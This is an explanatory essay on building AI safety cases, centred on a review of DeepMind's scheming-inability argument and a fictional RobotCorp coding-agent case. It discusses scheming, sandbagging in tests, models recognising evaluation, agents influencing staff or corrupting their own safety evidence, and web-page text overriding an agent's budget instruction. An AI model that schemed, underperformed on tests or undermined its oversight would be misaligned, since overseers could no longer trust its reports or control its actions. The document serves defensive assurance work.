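Safety engineers normally start by defining the system and its surroundings and listing the hazards. They estimate each risk from the probability and severity of harm, remove the hazards they can and reduce the rest. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In Britain the test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the expense and effort of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The engineers record all this in a hazard log, which the safety case draws on.

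*Clear, Compelling Arguments* says that AI researchers tend to start near the end of this process. They test a finished model, find no dangerous behaviour and argue that it is safe to deploy. The York researchers contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash during tests.

Their CBRN example shows what an earlier start would add. The training data is too large for developers to remove all weapons knowledge from it, so they train the model on human feedback, and add deliberative alignment because that training is imperfect. But training on human feedback can also make a model sycophantic, meaning it tells users what they want to hear, and the risk owner has to decide whether to accept this. A report of weapons tests on the finished model would not include that decision.

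The researchers also question the focus on catastrophes, which one influential definition describes as causing at least billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. If developers train a model towards a badly specified goal, it is unclear whether this is a hazard from the beginning or only once the expected damage reaches that threshold. Most companies that deploy agents will never come near it, but they still need to identify their hazards.

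*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The York researchers also complain that the template rests its claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack directly on evidence, without an argument in between. They are right on this point. Adelard's notation lets writers omit an argument when it is obvious, but this one is not obvious, since tests cover only a sample of possible attacks.

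The AI researchers, many of them at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, have a reasonable defence. Buhl and colleagues suggest that safety cases for current systems could build on the arguments already implicit in companies' safety frameworks, mainly that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. If a model can't help with an attack however people use it, the details of its training matter much less. The researchers also call their documents "templates" and "sketches", and AISI staff list the choice of notation and of top-level goal among the open problems. The York example is partial too, since it takes its hazards as given and leaves every result blank. While methods are immature, a partial argument is useful because it shows which steps lack evidence and gives critics specific claims to challenge, but there is a danger that somebody will approve a deployment on the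 basis of one.

Google DeepMind has published a fuller argument of this type, claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. It claimed that such harm would require both situational awareness, meaning knowledge of the model's own circumstances, and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and that the model lacked at least one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six reviewers spent about four person-months examining the case. The team's own analysis of how harm could arise found that it might not require such stealth. Software faults have caused widespread disruption and large losses without any stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.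 In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

The Knight Capital example is weaker than the reviewers suggest, because the loss was below the $1 billion threshold they set for severe financial harm. CrowdStrike's update passed that threshold, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. In both cases, someone had access to a system where a single accepted change could do enormous damage, and the ordinary checks failed. An agent with permission to release software has the same kind of access. This supports the York researchers' main point, since anyone doing a hazard analysis would have started from that access and asked what could go wrong.

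### The BIG argument and AMLAS

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to put a complete argument together. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". A balanced argument weighs safety against other values such as fairness and human autonomy, an integrated one connects the social, engineering and technical questions, and a grounded one builds on established safety practice.

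The top level is an ethics argument about who benefits from the system and who bears its risks. One of its claims is that no group bears risk without any benefit. The refund shop's safety case would have trouble supporting this claim because it leaves out customers whose valid requests the agent refuses. The ethics argument rests on a safety argument for each system, which covers the model and the people, software and procedures around it. The system argument rests on arguments about the models, with separate patterns for models trained for one purpose and general-purpose models. The York frontier example is mostly about the model, so a company deploying an agent would still have to write the system argument.

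At the system level, engineers turn hazards into requirements. One example is a satellite service that detects wildfires and alerts the emergency services. Missing a fire is a hazard, so the service must identify 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures in the area of interest and report them within three hours of the fires starting. False alarms are also a hazard because they send firefighters to the wrong place, so they must not exceed the existing service's average of 52 a month. This limit also rules out a system that meets the first requirement by reporting fires everywhere.

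For models trained for one purpose, Habli and colleagues use AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Its top-level claim is that, in a defined environment, the model satisfies the safety requirements set for it in the system argument. The developer supports this claim in six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. At the data stage, for example, the developer must argue that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

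A model that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis shows what the method adds. The drugs, vasopressors, raise blood pressure, and a sudden change of dose can harm the patient. The researchers counted a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses as large. Clinicians had made such changes in 3% of 2,160 cases, and the original model recommended them in 35%. The researchers added information about dose changes to the model's inputs and a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

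λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0).

The penalty is zero for changes up to the limit and grows with any excess, and λ sets its weight. After retraining, the model recommended large changes in 8% of the same cases. This is a big improvement, but still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. The test also measured only recommendations, not whether patients did better. Still, the chain from hazard to requirement to training to test result is complete, and a reviewer can check each step.

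A shop that rents a language model cannot follow AMLAS fully, because it has no control over the training data or process. It can still do the scoping, set requirements, verify the model on its own refund requests and monitor the deployment. Its instructions and policy text partly take the place of training, so they need the same scrutiny for gaps and contradictions. For everything else, the shop depends on what the supplier discloses.

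### Types of claim, argument and evidence

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted the parts of an AI safety case into types. An assertion-based claim is that a system is safe outright or at least as safe as something else. A constrained claim holds only within stated limits, and one variety adds that the system will detect when it leaves those limits and move to a safe state. A capability-limited claim is that the system cannot do the dangerous thing. The reason may be a control around the model, such as restricted access to tools, or something intrinsic to the model, such as a trained refusal.

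Arguments can be demonstrative (several safeguards together are enough), comparative, risk-based, causal, capability-oriented or normative, which means that they appeal to a rule or standard. The evidence can be empirical tests, comparisons with other systems, risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, operational records or studies of a model's internal mechanisms. The types overlap by design. The refund agent's subclaims fit them roughly as follows:

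| Subclaim | Type of claim | Type of argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a named person validly granted the authority | Assertion-based, outright | Normative: the grant follows the company's rules | Operational: signed grant and register |
| B: no action outside the grant can take effect | Capability-limited, through a control | Capability-oriented | Empirical tests of the gate; operational inventory of keys; possibly a formal proof of the rules |
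| C: wrong refunds within the grant are rare enough | Constrained to this policy and version | Risk-based, with a numerical threshold | Empirical tests; operational sample of live refunds |
| D: an auditor can reconstruct every action | Assertion-based for completeness; capability-limited for the agent's inability to alter records | Demonstrative | Operational access settings; empirical reconstruction exercise |
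| E: staff notice errors, stop the agent and repair the damage in time | Constrained, with detection and a safe state | Demonstrative: staff are a further barrier | None until the shop holds a drill |

Goal A fits the taxonomy worst, because the taxonomy classifies claims about how safe a system is, while goal A concerns whether a person had the right to grant something. The shop can record the grant as governance evidence, but none of the claim types prompts anyone to ask for it.

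The classification is most useful for goal B. "The agent will not refund more than £100" could rest on the model's training or on the gate. The shop can inspect the gate's rules and argue deductively from them, provided that every payment passes through the gate. It can only test a sample of the model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues describe both arguments as mainly deductive in their summary, but this overstates the argument from trained refusals, because a model that refused 1,000 forbidden requests may still grant the next one.

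They also found that at most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring and governance after deployment. Many comparative claims relied on a baseline without establishing how safe it was. A claim that an AI system is no worse than an organization's staff means little if nobody has measured the staff's errors.

### Language models as authors and reviewers

Safety cases are long and constantly go out of date, so researchers have tried using language models to write and review them. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash human-written GSN cases from healthcare, cars and computing, converted into structured prose. The models reviewed each case against four criteria from the GSN standard: whether a reader can follow the argument, whether its structure is correct, whether it is complete and unambiguous, and whether it withstands criticism. The researchers tried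 plain instructions, step-by-step instructions, and the same steps with a sample review, then rated the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness.

DeepSeek-R1 did best and GPT-4.1 came second. The models found some real problems, but they also invented others and made comments too general to act on, so the researchers concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. Much stronger models have come out since, and we can't infer much from these results about how well they would do. But even a much better model could not have discovered from the document alone that the Nimrod's fire suppression system did not exist.

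Models can also look for defeaters, and Yu and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 that used OpenAI's GPT models to do so. Researchers in this area judged the results by qualities such as coherence, usefulness and reasonableness, but a defeater can score well on all of these and still fail to identify the flaw that matters. A better test would be to plant known faults in a safety case and count how many the model finds. A 2025 review by Graydon and Lehman concluded that it was too early to say whether language models can do assurance work.

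*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) tested whether software could distinguish human-written cases from those written by GPT-4o. It represented each case as a graph of linked elements and trained a neural network on the text and the links. The network achieved an F1 score of about 0.94, where F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect. However, the data contained 217 machine-written GSN cases and only seven human-written ones. A program that labelled all of them machine-written would score about 0.98 on the machine-written class, so the result means little unless the score gives both classes equal weight. The dataset also has 39 human-written arguments about drones, but their format is different, so the network could recognise them by format alone.

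Ikhwantri and Marijan also concluded that GPT-4o reproduced the content of human-written cases better than their structure. In two collections, the machine-written cases matched 99% and 75% of the human-written elements, but the F1 scores for the links between matched elements were only 0.18 and 0.50. Both results are uncertain. The method pairs elements even when their texts have little in common, and the average similarity was about 0.1 or less on a scale where 1 means identical, so the match rates may mainly reflect how many elements each case contained. The original datasets of machine-written cases had no links, and the researchers asked GPT-4o to add them afterwards, which may partly explain the low link scores.

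A company could reasonably use a model to draft a diagram, check it for missing support and suggest objections. But the company should not count the same model's approval as an independent review, because a model that misses a hazard when writing the case may well miss it again when reviewing the case.

### Adapting the notation to agents

Most of GSN needs no change for agents. Goals, strategies, solutions, assumptions, justifications, confidence points and the marks for unfinished branches work the same way for a refund agent as for an aircraft. But a safety case for an agent must state some information that engineers could once take for granted.

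One addition is a full description of the deployment. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind's claim covered only the language model or also its memory, tools and safeguards. "Internal deployment" was also vague, since it could have meant use by a few research teams or by a company with about 185,000 employees. The refund shop's case already lists the parts of its deployment in a context box, which should also state who can send text to the agent. The authority branch also needs its own goal, because the York template has no place for it.

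Another addition is an expiry date, with a reason for choosing it. Google DeepMind based its testing rules on the assumption that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, later models would also stay below the critical level until the next regular test. Barrett and colleagues object that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities the argument depends on. They want each safety case to include what observation would invalidate it.

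The refund shop's case ends on 31 May, but it should lapse earlier if any part of the deployment changes or somebody creates another payment key. It should also lapse if the weekly sample clearly shows that more than 1.25% of refunds are wrong. If the supplier does not announce its updates, the shop can rerun a fixed set of requests every day and investigate when the answers shift, though this will miss some changes. The date is easier to enforce, because the gate can block every payment after 31 May until someone renews the case.

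## A coding agent for a robotics company: a full argument and its unresolved objections

A refund agent's mistakes cost money, whereas a coding agent that writes software for robots could injure someone, perhaps years after it wrote the faulty code. In their August 2026 study of how well decision-makers understand safety cases, Barrett and colleagues spent 12 weeks building an argument for such an agent at RobotCorp, a fictional company that plans to use one based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. The team designed controls on paper and listed the tests needed to check them, but gathered almost none of the evidence. The study therefore doesn't show whether a coding agent is safe, but it is useful because it follows the argument down to individual controls and lists the objections that the team could not answer.

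Four people from safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy carried out the trial. A team leader and Robin Bloomfield, who had developed the method they were testing, supported them. They chose Gemini 2.5, by then more than a year old, because DeepMind had published a safety argument for it that RobotCorp might be able to reuse.

### The agent and its limits

RobotCorp's robots work beside people in places such as car factories and biology laboratories. The company already has a safety case for human-written code. Its chief executive wants an agent to write product code faster and more cheaply, so the safety team must examine the risks the agent adds, from both ordinary mistakes and scheming. Scheming here means intentionally and covertly pursuing an aim that conflicts with RobotCorp's intentions.

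The top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Harm is unacceptable if it costs more than $10 million, kills anyone or injures more than one person. The definition counts harm over the whole life of the products that contain the agent's code, so the three-month limit only makes sense if it applies to when the agent works, not when the harm occurs.

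Read literally, the definition allows an accident that cripples one worker, which is hard to reconcile with the company's demand for a very low risk of physical harm. The team also admits it has no derivation for the figure of 1 in 10,000. Over a year the figure comes to about 1 in 2,500, so 2,500 companies that each just met this standard could expect about one unacceptable harm a year between them.

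The system boundary includes the model as RobotCorp has configured it, the software around it (the scaffold), its permissions, the controls that check its code, the safeguards on the robots and the monitoring of the company's other systems. It excludes the model as DeepMind supplies it, the internet, the company's corporate functions, regulators and the decision-maker. RobotCorp's safety case for the configured agent therefore relies on a model that RobotCorp cannot vouch for.

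A configuration consists of a model version, a scaffold and a set of permissions. The claim covers updates during the three months on the condition that any update, such as a move from Gemini 2.5 to 2.6, suspends the agent's right to merge code (add it to the shared product code) until the team has repeated the validation. Until then, the agent can only propose changes. This is a good way to enforce the rule that changing any part makes a new deployment, because the agent loses a permission automatically and nobody has to remember to review the case.

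One member of the team noticed a gap in the rule. The agent may become more capable without an update, as it accumulates context and becomes familiar with the code and its reviewers. Stored memory is not part of the configuration, so its growth would not trigger a new validation. RobotCorp could add the memory to the configuration or clear it at fixed intervals.

### Assurance 2.0

The team used Assurance 2.0, a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby that builds on the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation. It allows only five types of argument step, called blocks. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent. Concretion gives a vague term a precise meaning, as RobotCorp does with "unacceptable harm". Calculation derives one value from others, and evidence incorporation connects a claim to a test result or document.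 Each type calls for a known kind of warrant, so a reviewer can quickly see when a warrant is missing.

Engineers then examine the argument in three ways. In the positive analysis, they check whether the steps are logically valid, the warrants hold in the real world and the evidence supports the claims attached to it. In the negative analysis, they search for defeaters, and in the residual-risk analysis, they address the doubts that remain. They aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single measurement can express how much confidence a case deserves. Their later paper, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), lists probabilistic assessment as a separate perspective.

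RobotCorp's case went through only part of this process. The team checked an earlier version and found that the top-level claim would follow if every assumption, warrant and item of evidence held. It also collected 18 defeaters, but did not attempt the residual-risk analysis because the case was too immature. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simple measure, the number of resolved defeaters out of the total. RobotCorp would score 1 out of 18, counting only fully resolved defeaters. But anyone could raise such a score by listing trivial objections and answering them, so it matters more which defeaters remain.

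### Why RobotCorp could not reuse DeepMind's argument

In its own safety case, RobotCorp hoped to reuse DeepMind's 2025 argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth or the situational awareness to cause severe harm by scheming.

One obstacle was that DeepMind had written the argument for use inside Google. DeepMind assumed that the company's oversight would work at least as well on an AI system as on employees. It called this an inability argument, but the argument depends on controls around the model that a customer does not get when buying access to the model. RobotCorp could not copy those controls either. Barrett and colleagues examined DeepMind's argument and found no description of who reviewed the model's work, what powers those reviewers had, how fast they could intervene or how they would shut the model down.

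The harm threshold was also far too high for RobotCorp. DeepMind left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers assumed it meant losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. RobotCorp's financial limit is 100 times lower, and a single death exceeds its limit for loss of life. Evidence that an agent cannot cause a billion-dollar disaster does little to show that its code could not make a robot arm strike somebody.

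Finally, the argument had unresolved defeaters. DeepMind had identified some of them itself without explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable. The most serious concern the tests. The reviewers judged that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and that two others were weak evidence against it. DeepMind had also tested the model without the tools and accumulated memory that an agent would have in use, and had taken no measures against sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test).

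A formula that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for thinking about evidence shows why sandbagging matters so much. It compares how probable the evidence *e* is if the claim *c* is true with how probable it is if the claim is false:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

The result is near 1 for strong evidence and near 0 for worthless evidence. Suppose a model without stealth would fail the tests 95% of the time and a model with it would fail 10% of the time. A failure then scores 0.85/1.05, or about 0.81. If a stealthy model might hide its ability and so fail 60% of the time, the same failure scores only 0.35/1.55, or about 0.23. These figures are invented, and the reviewers declined to publish any of their own because the probabilities are so subjective. They concluded instead that the tests moderately support the claim that the model lacks such stealth on DeepMind's tasks,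 and weakly support the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment.

The reviewers held DeepMind's argument to the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether the company had used it to make such a decision or meant it as research. Stephen Barrett led both the review and the RobotCorp study, so the study does not independently confirm the review. But the first two obstacles, that RobotCorp is not Google and that its limits are lower, don't depend on anyone's view of the tests.

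RobotCorp's case still contains DeepMind's argument as a branch meant to add confidence, although other parts of the study describe that argument as flawed. The team acknowledges the inconsistency and expects to delete the branch.

### What a model supplier could provide

Other industries' standard answer to RobotCorp's problem is a component safety case, a supplier's safety argument for a part, written so that the builder of a larger system can rely on it. Suppose a company makes brake-pedal sensors without knowing which cars will contain them. It can assume that each car will compare the sensor with a second one, write down that assumption and claim a failure rate based on it. The car maker then has to fit the second sensor or make a different argument. ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". IEC 61508, the general standard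 for electronic safety systems, requires a safety manual for components, and the railway standard EN 50129 has "safety application conditions".

The RobotCorp team wants suppliers of frontier models to do the same. A supplier would state the conditions of use under which its claims hold and the customer's resulting duties. It would describe how the model fails and how people can attack it, with reliability data. It would also publish its capability tests in a form that helps customers decide how strong an adversary their controls must withstand. All of this would refer to an identified version of the model. For the refund shop, the supplier might report how often a particular version misapplies a written returns policy, on condition that the customer enforces payment limits outside the model. That would give the shop a starting point for goal C and confirm that it needs the gate in goal B.

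A language model is harder to assess as a component than a sensor, because a sensor has a few inputs with known ranges and a model can receive any text. Lee and colleagues argue that nobody can assess an AI model's safety properties independently of the system around it. An error rate measured on the supplier's sample policies may not hold for the shop's own policies, so the shop would still have to run tests. Conditions of use could also turn into disclaimers. A supplier that requires "adequate human oversight" shifts the blame to its customers without telling them what oversight is adequate. Conditions are useful only if customers can check whether they meet them.

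The strongest claim a supplier could offer is an inability claim that assumes nothing about oversight. The team expects such claims to fail for the most capable models as abilities grow, and cites a 2026 incident involving an OpenAI agent and the AI company Hugging Face. A claim that the model is safe everywhere because it shares its users' aims would serve customers just as well, but the team knew of no such case. So for now suppliers can realistically offer conditions, failure data and test results, and customers have to build the controls. Even this would save thousands of companies from separately rediscovering the same model's faults.

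### From the top-level claim to the evidence

Without a usable component case, RobotCorp had to write its own argument. The upper part of the tree divides the permitted probability of harm among its branches:

- C0: the agent causes unacceptable harm (below 1 in 10,000)
  - C1: harm involving human malice (below 1 in 20,000), left to a separate safety case
  - C2: harm without human malice (below 1 in 20,000)
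    - C2.1: harm from mistakes (below 1 in 40,000), left to a separate safety case
    - C2.2: harm from scheming (below 1 in 40,000)
      - PC.C0: through the robots' product code (below 1 in 40,000)
        - PC.C1: the agent lacks the ability to scheme (DeepMind's argument)
        - PC.C2: physical safeguards on the robot prevent harm from bad code
        - PC.C3: code oversight prevents or detects harmful code before it is merged
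      - NP.C0: by other routes (no figure yet)

The warrant for the splits is that every harm scenario belongs to exactly one branch, so the probabilities can be added. A scenario with several causes goes to the branch of the dominant cause. The team has not tried this rule on such scenarios, so it recorded a defeater. The probabilities also don't add up yet, because the product-code branch uses the whole 1 in 40,000 allowed for scheming and leaves nothing for the other routes.

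Leaving mistakes to another safety case is a large omission, since a coding agent can write a dangerous bug without any hidden aims. The physical safeguards under PC.C2 already supply part of the missing argument. They include hard limits that software cannot override and monitoring that runs independently of it, and both work the same way whatever caused the bad code. These safeguards protect people better than they prevent financial losses, because a robot that stops safely whenever its software goes wrong can still halt a production line and cost a customer millions.

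The branch that the team developed furthest is PC.C3, on code oversight. It begins by defining the adversary. The agent is assumed to write code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and to know the code and the review process in full, but it cannot alter the checking tools or the record of where each change came from. The claim is that oversight catches at least a proportion *E* of harmful changes from such an adversary before they are merged, with few enough false alarms for developers to tolerate. Five subclaims support it:

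| Subclaim | Evidence to gather | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| C3.1: every merged change traces to an approved requirement or change ticket | The gate's error rate on a set of planted changes | The requirement itself may be wrong |
| C3.2: several automated tools with different methods check the code, and the agent cannot alter them | A measure of whether the tools miss the same faults; repeated attacks by testers | Tools chosen for their diversity may share blind spots |
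| C3.3: an analysis covers the agent's changes taken together | Detection rates on planted test cases | No established practice exists to calibrate it |
| C3.4: two people review safety-relevant changes, without seeing the agent's explanation at first | A trial of reviewers with and without the explanation | Independent reviewers can still miss a fault |
| C3.5: confirmed scheming suspends the agent and withdraws its code | A drill with a real alarm | Harmful code may already be in a build |

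The warrant is that these subclaims, which cover coverage, independence, analysis of combined changes and response, are together sufficient for PC.C3, provided that no single failure can defeat more than one of them. All the evidence in the table is marked "to be gathered".

The case gives *E* no value, but a rough calculation shows how demanding it would be. Suppose the agent makes one serious attempt in the three months, and the physical safeguards stop 99% of the harm from any bad code that gets through. Oversight can then miss at most one attempt in 400, because 1/400 × 1/100 = 1/40,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1,200 planted changes without a miss, by the same arithmetic that applied to accident-free flying hours. If the agent made ten attempts, it would take about 12,000. The calculation assumes that oversight and the physical safeguards fail independently.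 The planted changes must also be as hard to detect as the agent's own, or testers who are less skilled than the agent will make oversight look better than it is.

Still, *E* is a big improvement on what it replaced, because a claim about *E* can fail a test. RobotCorp had inherited from DeepMind the warrant that oversight works as well on AI systems as on people. The team withdrew that warrant because no measurement could show it to be false, so it gave no protection.

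### The objections rated high

The team rated six of its 18 defeaters high. Three of the six concern the branch taken from DeepMind: a model may recognise that it is being tested, both halves of the argument rest on the same kind of test, and tools and memory may give an agent abilities that the tested model lacked. Deleting the branch will remove all three from the list, but the one about tools and memory will still matter in deciding how strong the oversight has to be.

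Another high-rated defeater is that an AI agent may act faster than people can respond. RobotCorp's main answer is to block code from being merged until it has passed the checks. This works for problems that the checks catch. If a later analysis finds a problem in merged code, staff must trace and withdraw everything the agent has contributed since the last verified version. Suspending the agent does not fix robots already in customers' factories, so a confirmed detection also triggers an audit of shipped software and, if necessary, a recall. The team counts what remains as residual risk and does not know whether audit and recall would work at scale.

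The fifth high-rated defeater challenges the warrant about independent failures. Several controls that share a weakness may give little more protection than one, as with the Nimrod's three reviewers. RobotCorp plans to measure whether its automated tools miss the same faults, but it would need similar evidence on whether its human reviewers miss the same faults as each other or as the tools.

The last defeater is that the company may not have identified every remaining risk. Working with the agent may change how employees behave in ways that nobody can foresee. The review of DeepMind's argument mentions some likely changes, including growing trust, alert fatigue and a habit of approving what the machine suggests. The RobotCorp team thinks more evidence or better arguments cannot resolve this defeater. That is true before deployment, but afterwards the company could occasionally plant known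 faults in the code and track the share that its reviewers catch. A fall in that share would be a safety performance indicator of the kind Aurora uses.

The team should not have "cancelled" four of the other defeaters, which concern the limits of human reviewers. It did so because the new argument no longer assumes that a reviewer can outperform the agent. But subclaim C3.4 still relies on human reviewers, and the same limits could keep *E* below its target. The new argument is still progress, because somebody can now measure the effect of these limits.

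A list of defeaters also includes only those its writers thought of. To find others, the team compared its case with guidance on insider risk from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, since a scheming agent resembles a disloyal employee. The comparison exposed several gaps. The case left out the influence an agent might have over staff and the help it might give to a malicious person who wanted access to company systems. It also barely covered motivation, because it assumed that the agent's aims were bad. The team had found none of these gaps when it checked the argument for internal consistency. The comparison took little effort, and any company could repeat it with guidance on fraud or employee misconduct.

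### When the agent can affect its own safety case

Reviewers use the tests, comments and change descriptions that a coding agent writes. If the agent also works on the checking tools or the safety case, it helps produce the evidence about itself. This can go wrong even without scheming, because an unreliable agent can damage a test tool or a record by accident. Barrett and colleagues raised the same concern in the review of DeepMind's argument, about a model deployed inside the company that builds its tests.

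RobotCorp's case deals with this in the branch on routes other than product code. It makes three claims:

- Anything the agent writes counts as evidence only after an independent check has confirmed it.
- The agent has not written or modified the tools that produce the evidence. A tool built with its help does not count towards the diversity that C3.2 requires.
- The safety case, the review and the decision lie outside the agent's permissions, and software enforces this.

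The team has not yet established any of these claims. Tests that the agent wrote still serve as evidence for the oversight branch, and the ban on using the agent for safety work is only a policy, which an employee in a hurry could ignore. The claim about tools may be the hardest to establish, because RobotCorp can keep its own agent away from its checking tools but may not know whether an outside supplier used the same model to write them.

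The refund shop needs the same separation on a smaller scale. Staff who check a random sample of refunds should read each customer's original message rather than the agent's summary of it. If the agent misread the message, its decision will look correct when checked against its summary.

### From deploying the agent to funding more work

RobotCorp first asked whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 for general use in the company. After finding the faults in DeepMind's argument, the team narrowed the question to a coding agent used only by product development, which kept the agent away from the engineers who build safety tools. The team still could not support a decision to deploy, because the controls did not exist. The head of product development would instead decide, at a project review, whether to pay for building the controls and gathering the evidence. Deployment would need a separate decision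 later.

The change is sensible because a decision to fund more work requires weaker evidence than a decision to deploy. A wrong decision to deploy could injure people, while a wrong decision to fund more work wastes money and the company can reverse it. The safety case now only has to show that a good argument would exist if the controls worked and the tests succeeded.

To decide whether to fund the project, the head of product development would also need information that a safety case does not contain. The team did not estimate how much the controls and tests would cost, how much productivity the agent would add, or how much of developers' time false alarms would take. It mentions other ways to write software faster, such as training engineers, outsourcing and better conventional tools, but does not compare them with the agent.

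Deciding by stages also creates two dangers. Once RobotCorp has spent a year on controls, its managers will find it harder to refuse deployment. One member of the team also feared that, if tests can never rule out sandbagging, the company would hold one similar review after another and still have to decide under the same uncertainty. The company could reduce both dangers by writing down at the first review what result would end the project, such as the controls failing to reach a minimum value for *E* by a certain date.

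The team credits these changes to its method, which it calls "generative". There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the method contributed. In the earlier review of DeepMind's argument, the reviewers raised many of their concerns on a first, unstructured reading, before the structured analysis developed them. However, they had studied the method the week before, which may have influenced that reading.

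### Testing the person who signs

A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, because they couldn't have written it otherwise. That inference is weaker now that language models can draft safety cases. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) also warns of the "illusion of explanatory depth", the tendency to believe you understand a complex system until you have to explain it step by step. A fluent safety case can strengthen this illusion in the manager who has to approve it.

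Bloomfield proposes two additions to the safety case. One, the Understanding Basis, explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. This includes looking for "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are not literally true but are true enough to aid understanding. The RobotCorp team examined four simplifications in DeepMind's argument, including the use of human stealth as a stand-in for AI stealth. None of them passed. Three had too little support and became defeaters, and the team had already replaced the fourth.

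The other addition is the Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decision-maker claims to understand the case well enough to decide. It covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the reasons for considering this decision and not another. For each of these, the decision-maker has to show an ability to reason about it, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. The RobotCorp team wrote tests for these abilities, such as:

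- explaining the system to a colleague without notes, then answering hostile questions;
- writing one page on the risks for a worker on a production line;
- predicting which claims would weaken after a change that an expert has kept secret until the test;
- finding errors that somebody has planted in an analysis;
- stating what evidence would reverse the recommendation.

Decision-makers may rely on other people's understanding, but they must say where they do so and why that is justified. They also keep a register of what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. In the trial, one entry is the internal architecture of Gemini 2.5, which does not matter to the decision. Another is the derivation of the 1 in 10,000 figure. The decision does depend on this, and the decision-maker does not understand it at all. The method requires somebody to close such a gap, justify relying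 on others or withhold the decision, so nobody could yet sign at the stage the trial had reached.

Nobody took any of the tests, so there is no evidence on how long they take, whether executives would agree to sit them or whether those who pass make better decisions. Test-takers would mark some of the tests themselves, which removes much of those tests' value. Four team members each dealt with one subject, but a real decision-maker would need to understand all four. The team also leaves open how a chief executive can justify trusting a technology chief who trusts a head of research who trusts the safety engineers. The one benefit it reports is that writing the statements forced members to admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to write.

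Even a perfect score would show only that someone understands the document, which may be as wrong about the system as the Nimrod's was. One of RobotCorp's tests largely avoids this problem by having the decision-maker write down a prediction and a confidence level before each result arrives from the testers who attack the controls. The prediction is then checked against the system's behavior rather than the document. The refund shop's finance director could do the same each week by predicting the error rate before seeing the staff's sample.

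## A booking agent: showing that an action was authorised

RobotCorp can insist that every change its coding agent makes traces back to an approved requirement, because it owns the requirements, the code and the agent's permissions. A holiday-booking agent, however, spends a user's money at another company. The booking service has not seen the user's request, but it has to decide within moments whether to charge her card.

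South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for the service to check that an action was authorised. In their holiday example, searching the web may need no permission, and access to the user's calendar works as it does for any calendar app. Buying the flight is harder, and they would authorise the agent to buy from specific booking services that store the card securely and enforce a spending limit. If the user instead pasted her card number into the agent's instructions and told it to keep to a budget, the only safeguard would be the model following that instruction, which text on a malicious web page might override.

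In the refund shop's safety case, the permission would support goal A, that a named person validly granted the agent its authority. The spending limit would support goal B, that no action outside the grant can take effect. The shop controls the gate that enforces its limits, but the traveller depends on a gate at another company.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose that Maya, an invented traveller, wants her agent to buy one return flight from London to Lisbon for at most £400.

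She first logs in to an identity provider, a company such as Google that vouches for its account holders. The provider issues an ID token, a signed file with information about her account. Anyone who has the provider's public key can detect a forged or altered token. "Sign in with" buttons on websites already work this way, using a standard called OpenID Connect.

Maya then registers the agent with the provider, or the agent's supplier does so in the background, and the agent gets its own identity token. The token contains at least a unique identifier and can also list what the agent cannot do. South and colleagues give the example of a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a patient's full record, including a video assessment that it cannot process, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat on the agent's diagnosis.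 If the portal had received a token listing this limitation, it could have prompted a person to watch the video.

Many people skip this registration and give the agent their password. *Back to the Future*, a post by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says this common practice leaves gaps in accountability. If Maya did this, the booking service would see only her account and could not tell the agent's purchases from hers.

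In the third step, Maya grants the authority. She will probably state it in ordinary language, so South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate her words into a structured rule for her to check and approve. The result is a delegation token, a signed credential that refers to both identity tokens and sets limits and an expiry date.

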